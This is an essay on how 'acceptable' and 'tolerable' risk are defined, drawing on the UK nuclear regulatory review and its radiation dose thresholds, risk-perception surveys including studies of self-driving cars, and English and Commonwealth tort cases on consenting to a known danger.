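The Prime Minister commissioned Fingleton's review to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without reducing safety. The review, published in November 2025, called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and partly blamed how regulators and companies were applying ALARP. Its clearest example of this problem involves a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year.

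The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. Regulators assume that every dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, and on this assumption each millisievert raises a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer by about 0.005%, or 0.00005. To find the yearly dose that carries a risk of 1 in a million, ONR divides one figure by the other:

0.000001 ÷ 0.00005 = 0.02 millisieverts.

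ONR made this its Basic Safety Objective for the dose that a nuclear site in normal operation gives to anyone outside it. Inspectors should not spend more time on a safety case (the document in which a company shows that its plant is safe) once it meets this objective. The upper limit is called the Basic Safety Level. For members of the public it is the legal limit of 1 millisievert a year, and for workers it is 20 millisieverts a year, which by the same arithmetic carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000.

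Fingleton considers the objective far too strict. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and someone in Cornwall receives about 8.3 because of radon in the ground. A transatlantic flight exposes a passenger to about 0.08 millisieverts, four times the yearly objective. The UK Health Security Agency recommends planning for no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year to the public from any one source, and nuclear operators in Canada and Japan typically use figures between 0.1 and 0.3.

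These comparisons do not settle the matter, because the person in Cornwall has radon from the local rock, while a neighbour of a power station receives the extra dose because someone decided to build there. HSE had noted in 1992 that people want such imposed risks kept very low. A better argument is the cost of the last small reductions. Fingleton describes how Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters to a reactor design during ONR's assessment, which reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit, the reduction was 0.0001 millisieverts a year, equivalent to an annual risk of death of 1 in 200 million. Even if 10,000 people had each received that benefit for 60 years, the filters would have prevented an expected 0.003 deaths, worth about £2,000 at HSE's 1992 value of a life.

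Fingleton's main complaint is that companies came to treat the point at which inspectors should stop pressing them as a target to reach. Defenders of the system reply that the objectives only guide inspectors and are not binding. ONR's policy partly supports them. A company may be justified in stopping short of the objective if going further would be grossly disproportionate, and it must go beyond the objective if it reasonably can. Some companies use this freedom. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing for more proportionate protection against earthquakes.

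Fingleton answers that ONR's guidance also describes the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that people naturally aim for something called an objective. Many companies find it easier to add a precaution than to argue with an inspector, and newcomers worry that arguing will damage their reputation. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to resist. The defenders are right about what the rules require, but people do seem to respond to them as Fingleton describes.

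The drift is also partly due to the original definition. Nuclear inspectors lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had not changed significantly. Fingleton calls such tightening a ratchet. But in 1992 HSE had expressly allowed regulators to set stricter benchmarks for new plants as technology improved, and had defined a tolerable risk as one to "reduce still further if and as we can". The cost test was supposed to stop this process once further reductions were no longer worthwhile. In Fingleton's view, regulators and companies had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

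### The promised new definition

Recommendation 6 of the review was that the government, instead of regulators, should define the tolerability of risk for the nuclear sector by June 2026. Fingleton argued that the definition depends on how much society values nuclear power compared with its dangers, a political judgement that had been left to regulators. He also wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to.

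That direction would change what the bottom region means. At present, an employer whose plant poses a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million must still fit a cheap device that would halve that risk, even though inspectors are unlikely to insist on it. Under the direction, the employer could normally leave the device out. "Broadly acceptable" would then be much closer in meaning to "acceptable" in paragraph 10, which describes a risk that people take pretty well as it is.

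In the November 2025 Budget, the Chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, set out how ministers would implement them. An independent expert panel would examine how the nuclear sector applies the framework, define the framework's terms more clearly for that sector and report by June. The panel would also compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and British regulators in other dangerous industries, and consider whether ministers should issue the direction that Fingleton wanted.

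Ministers also barred the panel from revising the legal dose limits, the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, or HSE's framework and its indicative numbers. So although the UK government promised to take responsibility for defining tolerability, the panel's job was mainly to decide how the nuclear sector should apply an existing definition. Ministers separately promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of 2026, after consulting industry and trade unions. If they do, employers may learn roughly what price, between £132,000 and £5 million, is high enough that they no longer have to buy a valve.

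ONR started revising its guidance before the panel had reported. On 27 July, ONR (2026) opened a consultation on new Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that its inspectors use to judge safety cases. It proposed to rename the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and stated that they "are not targets for dutyholders" (the companies responsible for safety). Once a plant meets a level, inspectors should not seek further improvements. This addresses Fingleton's complaint about the name, but companies that find it easier to comply than to argue may keep aiming for the number.

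ONR also proposed to raise the figure for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. On the usual assumption about radiation, the higher dose carries a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, five times the broadly acceptable level. ONR justified the change by citing the likely doses around existing and modern plants and how accurately anyone can measure them, not by arguing that people would now accept five times the risk. The proposed figure therefore depends more on where inspectors can usefully spend their time than on a view of what people find acceptable.

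The new definition was late. In July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings. It planned to update its risk framework once it had them and publish the final principles by the end of the year. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that in mid-September ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or would change to speed up licensing. At the end of that month, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The clarification of risk definitions was among the items more than 90 days overdue.

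Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex do not want the government to hurry. Their criticism, which appears in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), is that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks, and that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. That comparison matters to the definition of "tolerable" as well as to energy policy, because a risk is tolerable only for the sake of a benefit, and the benefit of a nuclear station is smaller if something safer could supply the same electricity at the same price.

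### What threshold "tolerable" implies

For a member of the public living near a large plant, the upper limit of a "tolerable" risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. An employer whose plant is below that limit must still make every reduction whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. A plant that poses a risk of 1 in 15,000 is tolerable if any further reduction would cost too much by that standard. The chemical works, at 1 in 50,000, is not tolerable while its owner refuses to buy a £200,000 valve that would halve the risk. Because a more dangerous plant can be tolerable when a safer one is not, a listener cannot infer a risk's probability from hearing it called tolerable.

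This duty requires more than the simple comparison of B with pL. On that comparison, the office manager could reasonably skip a £50 backup because she expected to lose only £25 without it. Under a duty like the one in *Edwards*, she would have to make the backup unless she could show that £50 was grossly disproportionate to £25, which she probably could not.

A tolerable risk can also become intolerable even if the danger stays the same. If the valve had cost £5 million, the works could have gone without it, and its neighbours' risk of 1 in 50,000 would have been tolerable. If a manufacturer then began selling the valve for £200,000, the same risk would become intolerable and the works would have to fit the valve.

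## Surveys that ask how much risk people would accept: thirty activities and self-driving cars

HSE set its limit for workers by looking at the risks of existing jobs. The American engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed a similar method in the journal *Science* in 1969. He used accident statistics to find out how much danger the public would accept from a technology in return for its benefits. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits. If so, the risks people run today show which risks they accept.

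Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. He also concluded that the public will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and got different curves. Starr had based his cube law partly on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the mine. After they subtracted the $2 an hour a miner would earn for the basic work, the extra pay rose roughly linearly with risk. For voluntary activities, doubling the benefit went with about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary ones, Starr had only four data points, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily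 because he had no figure for its benefit. Without that point, doubling the benefit went with roughly 64 times the risk. The two curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

People who run a risk may not know how large it is, or may never have approved of it. Better data would not have answered this objection, which also applies to HSE's limit for workers.

### The 1978 survey

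Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked people instead. Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and their husbands. The researchers gave them a list of thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, handguns, food colouring, police work and nuclear power.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans, keeping the original wording as far as they could. One group judged only the benefits to society, counting jobs, money and enjoyment and ignoring any deaths. The other group judged only the risk of dying. Each person ranked the thirty items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky or as beneficial as the lowest.

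Both groups then said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safer than it needed to be. Those who answered "too risky" also said how many times safer it would have to be, and those who thought it could be riskier said how many times riskier. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one that was "good enough", meaning that more safety would not justify restricting or changing the activity. The instructions also described the task as "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns.

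The researchers calculated the acceptable level by dividing an activity's risk score by the number of times safer participants said it should be. In 2013, participants gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

In 1978, half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that it was acceptable and 10% that it could be riskier. This counts against Starr's assumption, because people who lived with the supposedly optimum balance thought many of the risks too high. Participants gave up nothing by asking for more safety on a questionnaire, so they may have overstated some of their dissatisfaction, although the instructions told them to consider the cost of greater safety.

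The 1978 results gave some support to Starr on benefits. Existing risks were only weakly related to benefits, but participants judged higher levels of risk acceptable for more beneficial activities. The correlation was 0.42 in the group that had rated risks and 0.31 in the group that had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for at most about 18% of the variation in acceptable risk. Voluntariness mattered less than Starr had thought. Slovic and his co-authors report that familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

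The 2013 answers for eight of the activities were as follows. A figure below 1 means that people thought the activity could be riskier.

| Activity | Benefit score | Risk score | Times safer it should be (people who rated risk) | Times safer it should be (people who rated benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 58 | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
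| Police work | 61 | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Pesticides | 32 | 31 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Skiing | 21 | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Vaccinations | 70 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Some of these answers are hard to believe. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score and accepted their current level of risk, yet wanted skiing to be about ten times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between benefit and acceptable risk in 2013, but since the result rests on such answers, it is weak evidence that benefit no longer affects how much risk people accept.

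### Agreeing about the danger and disagreeing about acceptance

Suppose two neighbours both give motorcycles a risk score of 48. One thinks riders know what they are doing and would leave motorcycles as they are, which makes the acceptable level 48. The other wants them to be ten times safer, which makes it 4.8. If researchers had asked only whether motorcycles were acceptable, they might have concluded that the neighbours disagreed about how dangerous motorcycles are. The 1978 researchers asked about risk and acceptability separately, so they could tell whether people disagreed about the danger or about how much of it to accept.

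Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how much people agreed about the activities' risks and about how much safer the activities should be. They used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 if everyone ranks the items identically and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. In 2013 it was 0.37 for risk and between 0.21 and 0.28 for desired safety, so people agreed more about the dangers than about what was acceptable. In 1978 it was 0.50 for both.

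However, the risk scores were not pure probability estimates. *Rating the Risks* compared such scores with the best available figures for annual deaths from 25 of the activities. Experts' scores followed the death figures closely, but lay people's scores were only moderately related to them. This was not simply because lay people didn't know the figures. When asked directly for annual deaths, they gave estimates fairly close to the technical ones.

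League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty activities. When asked to imagine a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. Much of its high score therefore seems to reflect how severe people thought a disaster could be.

### When liking an activity lowers the estimate

Even when a survey asks separately whether people accept a risk and how likely they think harm is, the two answers may not be independent. A woman who loves skiing may accept its risk and also guess that few skiers get hurt, both because she loves it. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging how risky and how beneficial something is partly by how one feels about it. If people do this, they should see beneficial things as less risky, although in reality higher risk usually goes with higher return.

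Ganzach, Ellis and colleagues (2008) recount in *On the perception and operationalization of risk perception* that Alhakami and Slovic (1994) and Finucane and colleagues (2000) confirmed this prediction for technologies. Ganzach and colleagues found something similar when 36 business students rated eight investments. Each investment had two possible gains and one possible loss, all equally likely, so the chance of losing money was always one in three. Two investments could lose 30,000, but one could gain 120,000 or 140,000 and the other only 40,000 or 60,000.

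The students tended to rate investments with a higher expected return as less risky. The average correlation between expected return and rated risk was −0.38, about as strong as the correlation between the size of the possible loss and rated risk (0.35). In a second experiment, a separate group rated only risk, and the spread of outcomes mattered more to their ratings than the expected return. So the students' risk ratings partly reflected how attractive an investment was, but also what could go wrong.

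The students had been told the chance of a loss, so they had no reason to get it wrong. They may have used "risky" to mean something like "a bad bet". With skiing or nuclear power, people usually have to estimate the probability themselves, so their feelings can affect the estimate more.

Not everyone shows this effect. Slovic and his co-authors describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983), who sorted people by how they judged a set of hazards. Some people saw beneficial activities as low in risk and less beneficial ones as high in risk, as the affect heuristic predicts. Others judged some activities to be both very beneficial and very risky. This difference may be why the 1978 averages showed little relationship between risk and benefit. Another possible reason is that different people rated the risks and the benefits.

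The affect heuristic makes it harder to separate belief from acceptance in practice, but injury figures from the slopes can still test only the skier's estimate of the risk, not her willingness to ski. A 1980 report for the NRC, America's nuclear regulator, similarly argued that debates about acceptable risk become much clearer when people try to separate facts from values, though a clean separation is often impossible because each shapes the other.

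The heuristic changes what a listener can learn from "I'm fine with it". The listener may well be right that the skier thinks an accident is unlikely. But if she thinks so because she loves skiing, the listener can learn very little about the danger from her belief.

### How safe a self-driving car should be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) tried to find the accident rate that people would accept from self-driving cars without asking anyone to name a rate. They surveyed 499 people in China. About half considered ordinary cars and the rest considered self-driving ones, so no respondent compared the two.

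Participants read statistics on road deaths. They then saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The fatal risks ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year. The researchers counted the last two ratings as acceptance and fitted a curve showing how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose. They could then read off the curve the risk that any given share of people would accept.

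Half the participants accepted a yearly risk of death of 2.1 in a million from human-driven cars, but only 0.5 in a million from self-driving ones, a ratio of 4.2. The ratio averaged 4.7 across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, and the researchers concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

The researchers called self-driving cars "unacceptable" if they were less safe than human drivers, "tolerable" if they were four to five times as safe, and "broadly acceptable" if they were a hundred times safer than current traffic, or roughly as safe as trains and airliners (Insurance Journal, 2018). Participants had not used the word "tolerable". HSE uses the same three labels, but its meaning of "tolerable" fits this result badly. Someone who tolerates a risk in HSE's sense still wants it reduced, and might well tick "hard to accept", which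 the researchers counted as a refusal.

The multiple is also easy to misread. It means that participants would accept four to five times as much risk from human drivers as from self-driving cars. ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* instead applied it to the world's actual rate of road deaths, 17.4 per 100,000, and arrived at an acceptable rate of three to five per 100,000. But half the Chinese participants would accept only 0.05 per 100,000 from self-driving cars, which is 60 to 100 times lower. The two figures differ so much because participants were also unwilling to accept the actual risk from human drivers. China had 18.8 road deaths per 100,000 people, about 90 times the risk that half of them would accept from ordinary cars.

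People in China still travelled by road every day, at a much higher risk than they said they would accept. This illustrates the objection to Starr very clearly.

### The replications, and Waymo's record

In *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the Chinese survey, one of the researchers called the results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports a later survey of 549 people in South Korea with the same kind of questions. The ratio was 5.5 for deaths. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

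Liu and his co-authors also tested the result by asking Korean students to imagine a taxi ride and rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable its risks were. When the self-driving taxi was as safe as the average human driver, the students rated it 4.0 and the human-driven taxi 4.6. Another group, told that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, rated it 4.6, the same as the human-driven taxi. This fits the original multiple, but the researchers did not test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have been rated just as highly.

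The students accepted less risk from the self-driving taxi even though they read that both taxis were equally safe. This could mean that acceptance is separate from probability, but it could also mean that the students did not believe the safety claim. They had less trust in how the self-driving taxi would drive, and in the researchers' analysis this lower trust, rather than fear or dread, accounted for the lower acceptance. A student who does not trust the taxi may think a crash is more likely, while her attitude to risk may be the same for both taxis. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask students how likely they thought a crash was.

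Fear did affect the students' willingness to ride. It was 4.6 for the equally safe self-driving taxi, compared with 6.1 for the human driver, and negative feelings explained more of that gap than trust did. So the students' judgments of acceptable risk and their willingness to ride had partly different causes.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By this measure, the cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, which is better than the Chinese and Korean multiples for injuries.

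However, Waymo counted crashes for a given amount of driving, while participants judged how many people in a population would be hurt or killed each year. Waymo's figure also covers injury crashes, whereas the multiple of four to five is for deaths. Even if deaths in South Korea fell by the same 82%, the yearly risk would drop from 85 to about 15 in a million, still seven times the risk that half the Korean participants accepted from self-driving cars.

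### Whether people had a number in mind

Few people have ever wondered how many times safer skiing should be. When a researcher asks, they may report a view they already hold or make up an answer on the spot. Fischhoff put the question in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*

The two American surveys suggest that people have a fairly stable sense of which activities are more dangerous, but don't attach stable numbers to them. The order of the thirty risks in 2013 was much the same as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. But the highest average risk score fell from 250 to 77, although both groups started from a score of 10 for the safest item. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants may just have used smaller numbers, without seeing any less difference between the risks.

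The answers about acceptance may depend even more on how researchers ask. The share of judgements that a risk was acceptable as it stood rose from 40% in the first survey to 66% in the second. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had become safer, or that League members had stricter standards. Online participants may also have chosen "presently acceptable" to finish sooner, since the survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3. That answer took them straight to the next activity, while any other answer brought up a further question.

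Anchoring is another problem, because people who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, even when it should not matter. People asked how many times safer driving should be may start from the present level and adjust. The Chinese and Korean participants had just read the road death figures before they saw a fixed list of risks. A list that stopped at 1 in 100,000 might have produced much higher limits. The ratio between the limits for the two kinds of car is probably more reliable than the limits themselves, because both groups saw the same figures and the same list.

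Even the ratio depends on how well people can tell small probabilities apart. Suppose that at every level of risk, 13 percentage points fewer people accept it from a self-driving car than from an ordinary one. If acceptance falls by 20 points whenever the risk becomes ten times greater, the self-driving car has to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to win the same support. If people hardly distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million, and acceptance falls by only 10 points, the same 13-point gap gives a multiple of 10^(13/10), or about 20. Liu and his co-authors acknowledge that people often struggle with very small numbers and that this could have affected their curves. Acceptance did fall steadily as the risks rose, but that doesn't show that people understood the numbers, because someone who sees eight risks in a series can put them in order without much idea of how large any of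 them is.

Some evidence suggests that the answers are not entirely made up. The 2013 participants wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer. South Korean researchers asked quite different questions and found that the actual risk of dying on the roads was about eight times what half the participants accepted from human drivers. The Chinese figure of 90 is far higher, though, so people may well have a real wish for safer roads without having any particular number in mind.

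Averages are also a problem here, as they were with the word "possible". If one person wants skiing to be 100 times safer and another is happy with it as it is, the geometric mean, which these researchers used, is 10 times safer, which neither person wants. The multiple of four to five for self-driving cars is even further from anyone's opinion, because it compares one group's answers about ordinary cars with another group's answers about self-driving ones.

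If half the participants accept a limit, the other half reject it. Fischhoff proposed in 1994 that a technology's risk should count as acceptable to society only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member. Under that rule, a pedestrian who never rides in driverless taxis but has to cross the road in front of them could object to them even if the average passenger was satisfied.

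## A passenger who stayed in a drunk driver's car: knowing a risk and agreeing to it

An injured passenger who accepted a danger may lose her right to compensation, whereas people lose nothing by calling a danger acceptable in a survey. In *Dann v Hamilton* (1939), the English High Court heard a claim from a woman who had taken a lift from a Mr Hamilton, knowing that he had been drinking. She turned down a chance to get out before the last stage of the journey, remarking in effect that what would happen would happen. Hamilton then crashed, killing himself and injuring her. Steinheimer noted in *Negligence* (1940) that nobody had compelled her to stay.

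Her remark contains no probability estimate. She may have thought a crash very unlikely, or thought it quite likely and seen no point in worrying.

Hamilton's side argued that the passenger had accepted the risk by accepting the lift. They relied on a maxim from Roman law, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that no wrong is done to a willing person. American lawyers usually call this assumption of risk. It is a complete defence, so a claimant who was "willing" in this sense recovers nothing, however badly the defendant behaved. Mr Justice Asquith, who ten years later wrote the "gross disproportion" test for mine owners, rejected the argument and awarded the passenger damages.

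One of his reasons was that she agreed to travel before Hamilton drove carelessly, so she could not have known the full extent of the risk. Asquith doubted whether anyone could license another person's negligence in advance, a difficulty that also affects standing permission given to software. He thought the maxim might apply more easily when the defendant's carelessness had already created a danger that the claimant could fully see, as when someone climbs a staircase after noticing that a step is missing.

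Asquith also used an analogy, which the High Court of Australia's *The Insurance Commissioner v Joyce* (1948) quotes at length. Suppose a passenger could have travelled another way but rides with a driver she knows has been careless in the past. Asquith did not believe that she consents to the driver's next careless act. He then asked whether it should matter if she expects bad driving because the driver has been drinking rather than because of the driver's record. "After much debate" with himself, he decided that it should not.

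He left room for an exception where the driver was so extremely and glaringly drunk that accepting a lift would be like meddling with an unexploded bomb or walking along the edge of an unfenced cliff. He found that Hamilton had not been that drunk.

### The worker under the crane

The House of Lords had already distinguished knowing about a danger from agreeing to bear it. In *Smith v Baker & Sons* (1891), a worker held a drill while two others took turns hitting it with a hammer. Nearby, a steam crane swung stones over his head. He knew this was dangerous and had complained, but he carried on working until a stone fell and hit him.

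A jury found for him. The Court of Appeal reversed the verdict because it held that he had voluntarily taken the risk, but the Lords restored it. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons*, the Lords decided that a worker does not lose his claim merely by working on when he knows of a danger. Whether he agreed to the danger is a question of fact, and the Lords saw no evidence that this worker had agreed to this particular risk. The textbook *Salmond on Torts*, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, drew the general lesson that knowledge of a danger "may be evidence of such an agreement, but it is nothing more".

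The worker's complaint proved that he knew about the stones, but it also suggested that he objected to them. He may have stayed because he needed the wages, like the miner whose pit was the only employer nearby.

This defence does sometimes defeat an employee's claim. In *ICI v Shatwell* (1964), two brothers who worked with explosives needed to test a detonator. A colleague had gone to fetch wires that would have let them test it from a safe distance, and would have been back within minutes. They went ahead without waiting or taking shelter, and the explosion injured both. One brother sued the company, arguing that it was responsible for the other's part in the accident. The lower courts awarded him half his damages, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing. Their employer had not pressed them to hurry, whereas the man with the drill could have avoided the stones only by refusing to work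 there.

### What the driving instructor did not give up

Before agreeing to teach a friend, Mrs Weston, to drive, Mr Nettleship checked that her insurance covered passengers. During a lesson she panicked at a bend, mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, and he broke his knee. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), she argued that he had accepted the risk by getting into a car with a learner.

In *Nettleship v Weston*, Lord Denning held that a person does not give up a claim just by knowing about the risk of injury or being willing to take it. There must be "an agreement to waive any claim for negligence", either express or implied. Nettleship had not agreed to this, because he had checked the insurance, which showed that he expected compensation if Weston injured him.

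A risk-acceptance statement expresses the willingness that Lord Denning considered insufficient. The difference between accepting a risk and waiving a claim also affects the threshold B/L. Suppose a lift is worth £20 to a passenger and an injury would cost her £100,000. If she has no right to compensation, her threshold is 20/100,000, or 0.02%. If she could recover £80,000 from the driver's insurer, her own loss would be £20,000 and her threshold would be 0.1%, five times as high. She might therefore accept the lift only if she could claim on the driver's insurance. If a court treated her acceptance as a waiver, it would hold her to terms she might have refused.

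Nettleship still lost half his damages because the court found that he was also at fault in the crash. This was contributory negligence, a claimant's failure to take reasonable care for their own safety. Since 1945, English courts have been able to reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the blame. In 1939, contributory negligence would usually have defeated the whole claim.

The result in Dann looks partly like luck. According to Moore's *Torts-Contributory Negligence-Volenti-Intoxicated Driver-Suit by Passenger-Apportionment*, Asquith's notes show that he encouraged the defence lawyer to add a plea of contributory negligence. The lawyer did not, so Asquith had to decide only whether the passenger had consented to the risk, not whether she had been foolish to stay.

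### The flight that counted as acceptance

In *Morris v Murray* (1990), two men had been drinking all day when one of them, who had a pilot's licence and a light aircraft, suggested a flight. The other drove them to the airfield. They started the engine, took off and crashed soon afterwards. The pilot died, and a post-mortem showed that he had drunk the equivalent of 17 whiskies. His passenger was seriously injured and sued the estate.

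In *Morris v Murray*, the Court of Appeal held that the passenger had accepted the risk, so he recovered nothing. The court described the danger as "both obvious and great" and found that he was not too drunk to appreciate it. By boarding the plane, he had implicitly waived his rights if the pilot failed to fly with reasonable care.

The passenger had agreed to the risk of a crash, but he would surely have refused if the pilot had asked for permission to injure him. He probably did not think about his legal rights on the way to the airfield, either. The court inferred the waiver from his conduct, and that inference depends on the view that nobody could sensibly board that plane and expect the pilot to be liable for his flying.

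Skene (1974), in *Voluntary Assumption of Risk and the Gratuitous Passenger*, describes the Canadian case *Miller v Decker* (1957), in which several young men set out to drink together before a dance and later crashed. Mr Justice Rand imagined a conversation that had not taken place, in which one of them suggested over the beer that the driver would be responsible for their safety, and the others told him to find another car. Rand therefore treated the injured passenger as having accepted the risk at the start of the evening, when they made their plans.

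A passenger who had not planned the drinking did better in *Stevens v Hoeberg* (1973). She had gone to a town some distance away to buy a wedding ring, and her companions bought a lot of beer on the trip. The judge held that she had not consented to the risk by sharing some of the beer, but he reduced her damages by 25% because she had passed up several chances to leave the car.

### Which danger, what choice, which right

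To decide whether someone accepted a risk, courts ask whether the person knew about the danger that caused the injury. In *White v Blackmore* (1972), a man watching a motor race stood near a safety rope that the organisers had set up badly. A car snagged the rope some distance away, and the rope flung him into the air and killed him. He had accepted the ordinary dangers of motor racing, but the court held that he had not accepted the risk from the rope because he did not know it was badly set up.

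It can be hard to establish whether a passenger knew that the driver was drunk. In *Brignall v Kelly* (1994), a blood test suggested that the driver would have been obviously drunk at the start of the journey. But his sober passenger had seen him drink only one pint of lager, had talked sensibly with him and had noticed nothing wrong on the walk to the car. The Court of Appeal did not blame the passenger. In the Joyce case, two men set off sober at five o'clock and crashed just before seven. At about nine a policeman found the driver very drunk and asleep under some bushes. Neither man gave evidence about the two hours before the crash. The High Court of Australia rejected the passenger's claim by two to one. Mr Justice Dixon dissented because nobody had proved that the passenger knew the driver's condition when he last got into the car.

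Judges also disagree about how narrowly to define a danger. Skene describes a group who drove at high speed over a series of hills so that the car would leave the ground at each crest. The passengers argued that they had accepted this danger only on the understanding that the brakes worked. The judge held that the risk they had accepted was "unlimited in the circumstances". This seems too broad, since a person can enjoy the jumps and still refuse to ride if she learns that the brakes don't work.

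Courts also ask whether the person could have refused. Dixon wrote that someone with "no real or practical choice" does not consent, even if they know the danger. He quoted an American restatement of the law, which gives the example of a parent who asks a driver known to be incompetent for a lift because there is no other way to get a seriously injured child to hospital. The parent may think a crash is quite likely and still be right to go.

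Finally, courts ask whether the passenger gave up her claim against the driver. She may have accepted a chance of injury but kept that claim, as Nettleship did.

The answers to these questions establish which dangers a passenger accepted, under what conditions, and whether the passenger kept the right to sue. They do not require a probability. If one passenger puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 5,000, but both know that the driver is drunk, could easily take a taxi and have said nothing about their rights, the tests give the same result for both.

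The size of the danger still matters as evidence. Asquith made an exception for extreme drunkenness, and the pilot's 17 whiskies helped to persuade the Court of Appeal that his passenger had given up his claim. In *Roggenkamp v Bennett* (1950), the High Court of Australia required that a claimant "fully appreciated" the danger, which comes close to asking how likely he thought harm was, but the judges did not look for a figure. The passenger and driver had shared at least eighteen drinks and walked unsteadily to the car, holding on to each other. The judges inferred that the passenger knew how dangerous the drive would be, and he lost.

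### The case for holding people to their choice

Dixon thought that Asquith had decided Dann wrongly. The passenger had full notice that Hamilton was unfit to drive, she was free to leave, and she had the risk in mind when she chose to stay. Dixon considered this a conscious acceptance of "the very risk for which she suffered". Chief Justice Latham said more bluntly that a person who gets into a car with an obviously drunk driver "chances it".

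Dixon's argument is a good objection to Asquith's analogy. A driver's past carelessness makes another mistake only somewhat more likely, while Hamilton was drunk that night and his passenger knew it. But Dixon moves quickly from her acceptance of the danger to the loss of her claim, and even if she expected to be hurt, she could also have expected Hamilton to pay for her injuries.

He preferred to avoid this objection by saying that a driver owes a passenger only the care that the passenger can reasonably expect, so someone who accepts a lift from a one-eyed driver cannot demand the skill of a driver with two eyes. On this view, a drunk driver who drives as badly as a drunk person can be expected to drive has not wronged his passenger, and no waiver is needed. The English Court of Appeal rejected this approach in *Nettleship v Weston* and held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified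 one. Lord Justice Megaw preferred the certainty of a general standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard".

The best-known American statement of the opposing view comes from Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, in *Murphy v Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929). Murphy was hurt on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island on which visitors tried to stay upright. He watched other people tumble, stepped on, fell and broke his kneecap. Asked at trial whether he had expected a fall, he answered, "I took a chance." Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home" and held that people who take part in such a sport accept its obvious and necessary dangers, as a fencer accepts the risk of a thrust.

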